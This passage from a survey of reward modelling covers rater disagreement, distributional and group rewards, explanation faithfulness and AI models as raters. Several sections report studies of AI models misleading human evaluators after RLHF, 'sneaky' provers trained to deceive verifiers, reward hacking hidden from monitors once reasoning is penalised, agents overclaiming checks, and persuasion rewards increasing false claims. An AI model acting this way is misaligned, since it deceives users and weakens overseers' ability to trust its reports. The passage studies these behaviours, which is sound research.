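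The paper's opening example is whether Malaysia's independence dates from 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when it joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. This is partly an ambiguity in the question, and an answer that explained both dates would resolve it.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied labels for hateful and offensive posts. It hypothesizes that reward models, like the classifiers it tested, may be overconfident where raters' values differ. It also acknowledges that with three raters per post, a 2–1 split could come from one rater misreading the post rather than from a difference in values.

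### Predicting a spread of rewards

One remedy is to predict a distribution of rewards for each output. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a model that outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, with

$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large $s$ is meant to flag outputs that divide people.

Zhang and colleagues changed how such a model learns. Their model predicts the distribution of the difference between two rewards and divides that distribution into bands. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training matches the predicted probability of each band to the share of raters who gave that label. For HelpSteer2, they also tried a model that predicts how many raters will give each score from 1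 to 5.

The measure of success was AUROC, which here is the chance that a model ranks a random divided pair as more divisive than a random agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
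| Mean and spread, original method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, new method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Share of each score | | | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional model detects pairs that divide raters better than Bradley–Terry trained on majority labels, by about 0.16 AUROC on MultiPref and 0.17 on HelpSteer2. The new mean-and-spread model does so without losing accuracy at predicting preferences. But an AUROC of 0.615 or 0.648 means many mistakes, so a developer who removed every flagged pair would discard many that raters agreed on. Training also requires several ratings per pair, which cost more than one.

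Torn raters and opposed camps can both produce a large predicted spread $s$, so the cause can't be identified from $s$ alone. A normal distribution also has a single peak, so it places most of its probability between two opposed camps, where there may be no raters. Strength labels help somewhat to separate the two cases, because committed raters should report significant preferences more often than torn raters.

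There is another difficulty if the data contain only which response won. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, doubling every mean and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. They therefore add two labels per response, stating whether it clears a low and a high quality threshold. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the normal scores of the shares that clear thresholds $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, then

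$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad \mu=\tau_1+s\,z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of raters place an argument above the lower threshold and 50% place it above the upper one, its mean is 1 and its spread is 1. If those shares are 69% and 50% for another argument, its mean is also 1 but its spread is 2.

The results depend on the test. A small Llama model trained on MultiPref and threshold labels from an AI judge scored 80.4% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 71.7% for Bradley–Terry. On another test, PPE-P, it scored 58.2%, compared with 59.3% for Bradley–Terry. Part of the RewardBench gain may come from the judge's extra information about quality rather than from modelling the spread. Training a Bradley–Terry model with the same labels would help settle this.

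Fang and colleagues also found that selecting outputs by a cautious reward, the mean minus a multiple of the spread, produced outputs that a separate reward model scored higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the same idea to make a reward model less likely to favour harmful responses when prompts were designed to get around safety training. The drawback for arguments is that the rule penalises whatever divides readers, so a model could score well by never taking a position that anyone objects to.

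### One reward per group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains a separate reward model for each group of raters. It starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. It then retrains each model on the choices of the raters assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. During reinforcement learning, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward, adjusts the language model to raise that group's reward, and checks again which group is lowest.

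They first measured what happens with a single reward model when one group outnumbers the other:

| Majority : minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Even at a 2:1 ratio of majority to minority preferences, the reward model predicts the minority's choices slightly worse than chance. A language model trained on the 10:1 reward beat the original model 55.1% of the time by the majority's standards and 45.1% by the minority's. With the worst-off rule, the figures were 57.5% and 60.0%, so in this case protecting the minority did not lower the win rate by the majority's standards.

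However, GPT-4 simulated the raters in each group by following written preferences, and there were 50 test prompts. In a smaller experiment, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones, but a single review can be both. Groups that want opposite things would show the trade-off more clearly. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) warns that protecting the worst-off group often harms average performance.

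Small groups also supply little data. When Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment in *SharedRep-RLHF*, the minority had to make up about 20% of raters before the original method brought it near parity. Their revised method learns common features from everyone's choices, then only a few weights for each group. It won up to 20% more comparisons than the original, but it helps only to the extent that the groups share preferences.

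They also prove that, under their assumptions, the lowest-reward group is the one whose ideal model would spread its outputs most evenly. This may be a group with mild preferences or a group of careless raters, whose random choices also produce small reward gaps. If the raters are careless, the rule would devote training to their noise.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) guards against noise by giving less weight to a minority group's choice the more it conflicts with a reward model trained on everyone. Strongly conflicting choices may well include more errors, but they are also where the group's different values would show most. The weighting can therefore suppress the differences that a separate reward for the group was supposed to preserve.

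### One reward per user

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for a separate reward for each user, which would avoid combining different people's preferences. But learning what each person wants is difficult. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built *Personalized RewardBench* to test this, using 2,830 pairs of responses in which one meets a particular user's criteria and the other deliberately avoids them. The best result in any subject area was 75.9%, from Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

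That model received no information about the user, so its score cannot measure personalisation. It probably benefited from differences in general quality, since human raters gave the rejected responses lower helpfulness scores (4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with 4.9 to 5.0). The four reward models designed for individual users did worse. Three scored between 58% and 68%, and the fourth, PAL, was close to chance. However, the test has only one question per user, which disadvantages methods that learn from repeated choices.

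In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), trained reward models correlated at only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalised answers. Those ratings came from trained raters, who agreed only moderately with one another. The user would be the best judge of a personalised answer, but then every user would have to provide ratings. A reward fitted to one user is also no use for a text with many readers, such as a speech or a published explanation.

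### Who chooses the weights

Chakraborty and colleagues show that training a single reward model on pooled preferences weights each group by its share of the data. Unless a developer chooses the weights, they depend on who was recruited to provide the preferences.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, and that they give these invented rewards:

| Style | Majority | Minority | Weighted 60:40 | Weighted equally | Lower of the two |
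|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 2 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 2 |
| Mixed | 7 | 6 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6 |
| Caveated | 3 | 9 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 3 |

Weighting by group size selects the direct style, while equal weights and the worst-off rule select the mixed style. More data would make the rewards more precise but could not determine which column to use.

The worst-off rule needs a common scale, even though it seems to need no weights. Bradley–Terry rewards have no fixed zero, because only the differences between rewards affect the predictions. Subtracting 4 from all the minority's rewards leaves every predicted choice the same, but the lower values become −2, 2 and 3, and the caveated style now wins. A developer therefore has to decide what counts as zero for each group before determining which is worst off.

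Other methods leave the choice open. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* mixes the average and the worst case, and the developer sets both the group weights and the mixture. *Projection Optimization* (2025) treats the worst-off rule as one extreme of a family of rules and also takes group weights as given. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* invokes Arrow's theorem, which proves that no voting rule can simultaneously meet a short list of reasonable conditions, but acknowledges that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to RLHF because RLHF works with continuous rewards. Even without the theorem, different weights produce different models, and a developer can at least publish the weights used.

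### From chatbot answers to arguments

The mathematics applies to any pairwise choices, including choices between arguments. Gienapp and colleagues also derived Bradley–Terry scores from comparisons of arguments, so a middling score could belong to an argument that everyone finds average or to one that half the raters love and half reject.

The causes of disagreement carry over less well to arguments. Most collections of arguments contain no refusals, and a developer could remove much of the disagreement about verbosity and format by holding length and layout constant, though raters would still differ over which premises are acceptable. Underspecified prompts do have a close counterpart in vague rating questions, such as whether premises are "sufficient", and clearer wording might reduce disagreement in both cases.

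A separate reward for each group makes sense only when both groups can be right. If a question has a ground truth, such as whether an executed prisoner was innocent, a separate reward for people who get it wrong would train a model to repeat their mistake. The same caution applies when several judges vote on a debate. Raters A and B are a mixed case. An argument that also answered objections might satisfy both, but no wording will reconcile readers who disagree about how much risk of killing an innocent person a state may accept.

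Researchers could test whether the main finding carries over to arguments by training a reward model on an argument-quality dataset that retains individual ratings. Comparing the model's score gaps on pairs where raters agreed and pairs where they were divided would show whether it is as decisive about arguments as Zhang and colleagues' models were about chatbot answers.

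## What ratings of explanations and persuasive texts leave out

A reward model can learn only what raters respond to, and a rater scoring an explanation usually sees only the text. Some qualities that a developer wants in an explanation are hard or impossible to judge from the text alone.

### Clear, convincing, correct and faithful

An explanation is *clear* if its reader can follow it and *convincing* if the reader comes to believe the answer. It is *correct* if its statements are true and support the answer, and *faithful* if it describes how the model actually reached the answer.

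Suppose a user asks a model whether 91 is a prime number. The prompt happens to include a colleague's note with an answer, and the model copies it. The model could then give any of these explanations:

| Explanation | Clear | Convincing | Correct | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not prime, because 7 × 13 = 91 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Not prime, because $2^{90}$ leaves a remainder of 64 when divided by 91, and if 91 were prime the remainder would be 1 | To few readers | To few readers | Yes | No |
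| Prime, because it is odd, its digits don't add up to a multiple of 3 and it doesn't end in 5 | Yes | To many readers | No | No |
| Not prime, because the note says so | Yes | To readers who trust the note | Right answer, but no proof | Yes |

Almost any rater would give the explanation "7 × 13 = 91" top marks. It deserves them as mathematics, but it doesn't show the reader how the model reached its answer. The model followed the note, and would have answered that 91 is prime if that had been written in the note.

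A rater can check the multiplication in seconds, but most explanations take much longer, so a rating of correctness often reflects only whether the text looks right. Reading more carefully doesn't show whether an explanation is faithful, because a model that factorised the number and a model that copied the note could write the same words.

The taxonomy of argument quality has dimensions for clarity, persuasive effect and, roughly, correctness (under cogency). None of its 15 dimensions covers faithfulness, which is whether the stated reasons are the ones that led to the conclusion. Most arguments don't need to be judged on this. A debater who has to argue for abolishing the death penalty isn't claiming to have reached that view through the reasons in the speech. But an explanation of a model's answer usually implies that the model reached the answer through the reasons given, and people may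 rely on that when they decide whether to trust the model's next answer.

### Same label, different reasons

Raters who choose the same label can also disagree about the reasons for it. In the LiveNLI dataset, raters judged whether one sentence followed from another, as in *VariErr NLI*, and explained each label. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) reports that raters gave different reasons for the same label in 16 of 122 items. In one item about planes, some raters chose "neutral" because they doubted whether a view was true, while others accepted the view but doubted whether planes alone would be enough. A later paper on the same data, *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), describes the explanations in these 16 items as very different, so smaller differences may be more common.

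Raters can also choose different labels for the same reason. In an example from *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025), two raters who disagreed on the label both reasoned that the first sentence didn't mention something. Asking raters to highlight the words that mattered doesn't reliably show their reasoning either. *LiTEx* (2025) shows that raters can highlight the same words and give different explanations, or highlight different words and give the same explanation.

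A rater probably compares an explanation with the one they would have given. Two raters who both chose "neutral", but for different reasons, could therefore give the same explanation very different scores. A reward based on these scores may be unstable even when raters largely agree on the answers.

### Training on what looks right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people can still judge a model's outputs after training has rewarded the model for looking right. They used two tasks with known answers so they could compare people's approval with correctness.

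In the reading task, a small language model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one that imitated people's verdicts on such arguments and one based on general preferences between chatbot answers. In the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest of its tests. This rule was meant to mimic human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot. The reward's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63).

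Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes per answer in the reading task, with the passage available, and ten students had ten minutes per program. They judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which:

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
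| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The correctness of the answers hardly changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators' judgments became less accurate than random guessing. Their approval of wrong answers rose by 24 points while their overall approval rose by only 6, which suggests that they also rejected more correct answers.

Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort. The trained model's programs were harder to read and had fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied on running tests, but the tests they wrote were often too easy. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. In the reading task, the trained model invented more believable evidence and stopped contradicting itself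 halfway through an argument.

The reading experiment has a serious problem, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward models never saw the passage and the language model saw only about the first tenth of an average passage. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered from that excerpt. The model couldn't learn to answer correctly, so it could increase its reward only by arguing better. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

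They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. With the general reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much, but not all, of the original result.

The original study's first author replied that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other ways to check an argument. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, though they found that about 30% of its problem descriptions were also cut short.

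The experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which a competent developer would show the reward model the source material. It is better evidence about raters who see an argument but not the source material, since the reward models were in that position. The human evaluators were not much better off, because they had three minutes and a typical passage would take roughly 15 minutes to read.

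Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward only for correct answers. These models misled evaluators much less often, but their explanations in the reading task were so unconvincing that many evaluators chose "unsure". Because such a reward does not depend on the explanation, it does not by itself produce explanations that people can use.

### What persuasion costs in accuracy

There is no answer key for which side of a political argument is right, but many of the claims made in it can be true or false. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured both persuasion and accuracy. In the study, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of an assigned position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and a control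 group had no persuasive conversation. An AI model with web search checked 466,769 claims, and its accuracy scores correlated with those of professional fact-checkers at 0.84.

The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the language model wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one, which is best-of-$n$ sampling applied to persuasion. They also tried training the language model to imitate the most persuasive conversations. The table shows both results for Meta's Llama models, along with a comparison of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o:

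| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks each reply | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 points |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 points | −12.53 points |

The most persuasive prompt told the model to use facts and evidence. It was 27% more persuasive than a prompt that only asked the model to be persuasive, but it also reduced the newer GPT-4o's accuracy from 78% of claims under other prompts to 62%.

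The reward model reduced accuracy slightly. Accuracy fell much more between the two versions of GPT-4o, but that drop is harder to interpret because OpenAI may have changed many things besides persuasiveness. The researchers assigned the reward model and the prompts at random, so those comparisons are better evidence of cause and effect.

The number of checkable claims a model made, true or not, predicted how persuasive it was, with each extra claim associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Making false claims didn't seem to help. When a Llama model was told to make things up, its inaccurate claims increased by 2.51 points but it became no more persuasive. Rewarding a model for changing minds therefore encourages it to make more claims, and a model that makes more claims gets more of them wrong. In the most persuasive setups, models made 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7% were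 inaccurate, or between six and seven false claims. The average across all setups was 5.6 claims with 16.0% inaccurate, or about one.

These models are from 2025 or earlier. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI systems can now persuade people better than human experts can in written conversation, so a reward for persuasion has become easier to earn.

Checking each claim would not catch everything either. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. The share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%, but four kinds of misleading language also became more frequent in a test called Marketplace: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering. Paltering means misleading someone with true statements, so a fact-checker checking each sentence separately would pass it.

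### When training penalises written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can test whether this text is faithful by changing something in the prompt and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes such a test, using a prompt with a hint about the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match the hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

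Even partly faithful reasoning can help someone monitor a model. Naru News also describes OpenAI research on a model that could end its tests early to earn a reward without doing the task. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of cases, while one that also read its reasoning caught 95%.

Rewarding or penalising a model's written reasoning can make it a less reliable guide to what the model does. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

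Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also reports that signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. If shortcuts rose by the same amount, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and silent ones rose from 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the run by its reasoning would have seen a large improvement.

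In a comparable run where the penalty didn't cover the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. That supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change, but both figures come from one small run that was not part of any production model.

Leaving reasoning ungraded removes one pressure towards unfaithfulness, but reasoning can still become unfaithful. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models that learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning described actually solving the problem. This happened when training included a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. It may be because the original model's reasoning described honest attempts, so keeping that wording did not increase the penalty.

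### Testing what the reader can do

A developer can reward an explanation according to how well readers do on a task after reading it, instead of asking whether the explanation is good. The choice of task matters a great deal. Hackenburg and colleagues also measured an effect on readers, but the effect was a change of opinion, which counts as success whether or not the new opinion is right.

The simplest task is to answer questions about the subject. After reading that 91 = 7 × 13, a student might have to say whether 119 is prime. A student who understood the method will try small divisors and find 7 × 17, while one who only remembers that 91 isn't prime will have to guess. The questions also have to be new to the model writing the explanation, because otherwise it can earn the reward by including the answers.

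Another task is to catch errors. The reader sees an answer with its explanation and decides whether the answer is correct. If $c$ is the share of answers that are correct, $h$ the share of correct answers that the reader approves and $f$ the share of wrong answers that the reader approves, the reader's accuracy is

$$c\,h+(1-c)(1-f)$$

Accuracy can rise even as the reader gets worse at catching errors. Here are two invented readers:

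| | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Accuracy if 80% are correct | Accuracy if 50% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 40% | 76% | 70% |
| Persuasive explanation | 98% | 90% | 80% | 54% |

Explanations that persuade readers to approve nearly every answer seem to help when most answers are correct, but the harm is obvious when half are wrong. A developer who rewards reader accuracy therefore needs to include many wrong answers in the test, each with the most convincing defence available.

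Neither task tests faithfulness. A developer can test it by asking the reader to predict what the model will do on a different input. A reader who believes that the model factorised 91 will predict that it calls 91 composite whatever the colleague's note contains. If the developer changes the note to "prime" and the model's answer changes too, the prediction is wrong and the explanation loses its reward.

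The new inputs have to be ones where a faithful explanation would help the reader predict the model's answers. If a model is right 95% of the time, a reader who knows the subject can predict 95% of its answers without an explanation, by working out the correct ones. A useful test therefore concentrates on the model's mistakes and on changed prompts. Choosing what to change requires some idea of what might have influenced the model, since nobody would think to alter the note without suspecting that it mattered.

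### Prover–verifier games

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned error-catching into a training method, building on a 2021 proposal by Anil and colleagues. A large model, the prover, writes solutions to school maths problems, and a smaller model, the verifier, estimates whether each solution is correct. The prover is meant to write solutions that the verifier accepts, correct ones in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role.

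Each round starts by training the verifier on a balanced mix of correct and wrong solutions from earlier rounds. Reinforcement learning then trains the prover against the new verifier. Let $v$ be the verifier's score for a solution, and let $q$ be 1 if the solution suits the prover's role (correct when helpful, wrong when sneaky) and 0 otherwise. The reward $r(v,q)$ has to satisfy

$$r(v_1,1)>r(v_2,0)\ \text{ for all } v_1,v_2,\qquad r(v_1,1)>r(v_2,1)\ \text{ if } v_1>v_2$$

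A helpful prover always gets less reward for a wrong solution than for a correct one, however convincing the wrong one is. A reward model for persuasion doesn't have this condition, so it can reward a convincing wrong argument more than a correct one.

Kirchner and colleagues want the verifier to accept the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and to reject wrong solutions from any prover of the same kind (soundness). They prove that both hold perfectly if and only if the game has a certain equilibrium, in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the prover then gives its best response. The proof assumes that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, which isn't true of real language models, and training isn't guaranteed to find the equilibrium.

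In the experiment, training on correct answers alone gave the highest accuracy, but people with limited time found the solutions hard to check. This matches what Wen and colleagues saw in their reading task. Training with the game kept solutions easy to check but gave somewhat lower accuracy, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Although people took no part in the training, they got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions as training went on.

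People also got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. The verifier trained on new deceptions every round and became harder to fool, while people saw increasingly subtle errors without that practice. So the method makes an honest model easier to check, but it doesn't make people better at catching a dishonest one, and it also produces a model skilled at deceiving them.

### Where tests of readers fail

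The prover–verifier game needs problems with known answers, both to reward the prover and to train the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues call problems of this kind the easier case. Without an answer key, a developer can measure whether readers accept a solution but not whether it is correct.

Deliberate deceptions may also differ from a model's unintended errors. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity to spot flawed programs. It was almost perfect on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write such programs (an AUROC of 0.993), but did no better than guessing on their own RLHF-trained model. A reader or verifier who has practised on sneaky solutions might be similarly unprepared for unintended errors.

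A solution that is easy to check may still be unfaithful to the reasoning that produced it. Kirchner and colleagues define legibility without regard to how the prover reasoned, and argue that correctness matters more than faithfulness when the stakes are high. That is reasonable for a proof or a short program, which readers can check without knowing where it came from, but less so when people use the explanation to predict what the model will do next, as they do when they monitor it for shortcuts.

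Results also depend on the reader. The remainder of $2^{90}$ would help a mathematician but confuse most other people, so a model rewarded for helping one group may write badly for another. Choosing test readers raises the same question as choosing raters, although a developer can at least measure how much each group of readers learned.

A test could show whether readers of the death-penalty argument can state its premises, find its unstated assumption about risk, and name the objection that stricter standards of proof might be enough. Readers A and B would probably both pass, which would be good evidence that the argument is clear. But they could still disagree about whether its premises are sufficient, and no comprehension test could show which of them was right.

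## AI models as raters of arguments

A developer could replace Raters A and B with one AI model that rates every argument. This would remove disagreement between raters from the data, but the model's scores might still be inconsistent with each other, or differ from those that people or another model would give.

### Asking the same model twice

Language models usually generate text partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature, so the same prompt can produce two different ratings. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) gave three open models each prompt three times. When the models judged whether a summary was faithful to an article, alpha between runs of the same model was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. When they chose the better of two chatbot conversations, alpha was 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56 respectively. Even Qwen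 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the randomness, but it doesn't make the verdicts more accurate. On the summaries, Qwen 3 averaged 79.4% in a single run, 79.2% at temperature 0, and 80.6% when taking a vote across the three runs. Llama 3.1 showed the same pattern (59.1%, 58.4% and 61.4%). Voting helps because it averages out some of the random errors, which a model at temperature 0 would just repeat.

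In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, choose between two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. The answers were closely matched, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a question differed from its most common verdict. It took about 11 repeats for a majority vote to match the 50-repeat result 95% of the time.

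Eleven is more than the average suggests. If every question had a flip rate of $p=0.136$, a vote of three would be right with probability

$$1-\left[3p^2(1-p)+p^3\right]\approx0.95$$

But the flips were concentrated in 15 of the 29 questions, which had an average flip rate of 23.6%, compared with 2.9% for the other 14. On the high-flip questions, a vote needed 15 repeats to reach even 90%. A developer could save money by asking a few times and repeating further only when the first verdicts differ.

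Some of these flips may not be random. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between repeats, so a model that always preferred the first answer would split its verdicts about evenly. That could explain why one question still had a flip rate of 50% at temperature 0, though Yagubyan attributes that rate to small variations in how the provider's computers run the model. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning also changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

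These five models are all old or small by current standards, and newer ones are more consistent when they rate the same answers again. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models at temperature 0, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across the 16 models given repeat tests, test–retest reliability averaged 0.94 on MT-Bench, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, and 0.91 on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.98 on both.

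A narrow question also helps a model give consistent verdicts. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 cases in which an AI agent had not opened all the files it was supposed to check. It decided whether the agent had admitted this, left it out or claimed otherwise. All eight repeats of the judgment agreed in 91.1% of cases, and a single verdict matched the majority verdict 97.7% of the time.

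A model can be highly repeatable and still strongly biased. One that always picked the first answer, for example, would be perfectly repeatable as long as nobody swapped the order. Qwen 3 8B, the most repeatable model that Norman and colleagues tested, had a repeatability of 0.992 on MT-Bench but chose the answer in one particular position 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge.

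Position bias was much smaller in some newer models (50.4% for Claude Opus 4.6) but not in all of them (58.3% for GPT-5.4). Reversals in opposite directions cancel out in these averages. For the median model, swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs. Judging every pair in both orders reveals these reversals but requires twice as many judgments.

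### Twelve models marking essays

The most thorough test of AI models as raters is Sunkavalli's audit, which fixed its hypotheses and methods before collecting any data. It covered the 977 Brazilian practice essays described earlier and 1,400 English ones. On the Brazilian essays, the 12 models differed widely in severity even though their scores tracked human scores about equally well.

Correlation does not measure how severe a rater is, because subtracting 200 points from every score leaves it unchanged. On the 1,000-point scale, Llama 3.3 scored essays 30 points higher than people did on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. Yet their correlations with people's scores were similar, at 0.50 for Llama and 0.53 for Claude.

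Two trained people had scored each English essay, which gives a sense of how much severity normally varies. Their averages differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range, depending on the set of essays. The gap between the harshest and most lenient models was 15% to 33%. Eleven models will cover a wider range than two people, but when Sunkavalli compared standard deviations, the models' spread was still 8 to 15 times the human spread.

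Severity matters most when a score has to clear a fixed threshold or when the rater changes partway through. All five version changes that Sunkavalli tested shifted the scores:

| Change of model | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 → Llama 4 | −71 |

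The two Sonnet updates moved scores in opposite directions, so a developer can't predict the next shift from the last one. In four of the five cases, agreement with human scores clearly changed too. Pinning a version helps only while the provider keeps offering it, and Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 midway through the study.

Severity also varied with the quality of the essay. On the Brazilian essays, the models on average scored the weakest fifth 62 points higher than people did and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. Chance exaggerates this pattern, because an essay in the top fifth probably got a somewhat generous human score. To avoid this, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one person's scores and compared the models with the other person's. The models still compressed the scale on two of the four sets, but they did not on the third, and they stretched it on the fourth. Where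 compression occurs, it reduces the reward for turning a good essay into an excellent one.

Halo is the tendency for a general impression to influence scores on separate criteria. It may have affected the Dagstuhl experts, who scored 15 dimensions of each argument. The first analysis suggested that AI models showed more halo than trained people. But when Sunkavalli compared models and people on the same essays and criteria, one of the two people showed at least as much halo as any model, so it is still unclear whether models show more. Asking models to score each criterion in a separate request roughly halved their halo, and doing so could also help with rubric rewards.

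Repeating the scoring did little to improve accuracy. In Sunkavalli's study of the English essays, the error of the best model's three-run average was smaller than the typical difference between the two trained people on only one of the four sets. Random sampling also barely changed severity, with a difference of at most 9 points out of 1,000 on the Brazilian essays.

### What calibration repaired

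The obvious remedy is to have people score some of the essays and then adjust the model's scores to match. Sunkavalli tried several adjustments on the Brazilian essays and measured the typical error (root mean square) on other essays, averaged over the models:

| Adjustment | Essays scored by people | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Add or subtract a constant | 10 | 167 |
| Add or subtract a constant | 100 | 160 |
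| Fit a straight line | 100 | 154 |
| Match the whole distribution of human scores | 100 | 178 |

Adjusting the models with ten essays produced most of the improvement, but the improvement was small. The standard deviation of the human scores was about 180 points, so giving every essay the average human score would produce a typical error of about 180 points. The unadjusted models had larger errors than this baseline, and the best adjustment had an error about 14% below it.

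More human-scored essays would hardly help. If human scores have standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlate with the model's scores at $r$, the smallest error that any straight-line adjustment can achieve is

$$\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\approx180\times\sqrt{1-0.515^2}\approx154$$

using the models' average correlation. The adjustment had already reached this limit, and only ratings that track the human scores more closely could go below it. Matching the whole distribution does worse because it stretches the model's scores until they vary as much as the human ones, errors included. That alone predicts an error of about 177, so Sunkavalli's explanation that this method overfitted may not be needed. Some of the remaining error also lies in the human scores.

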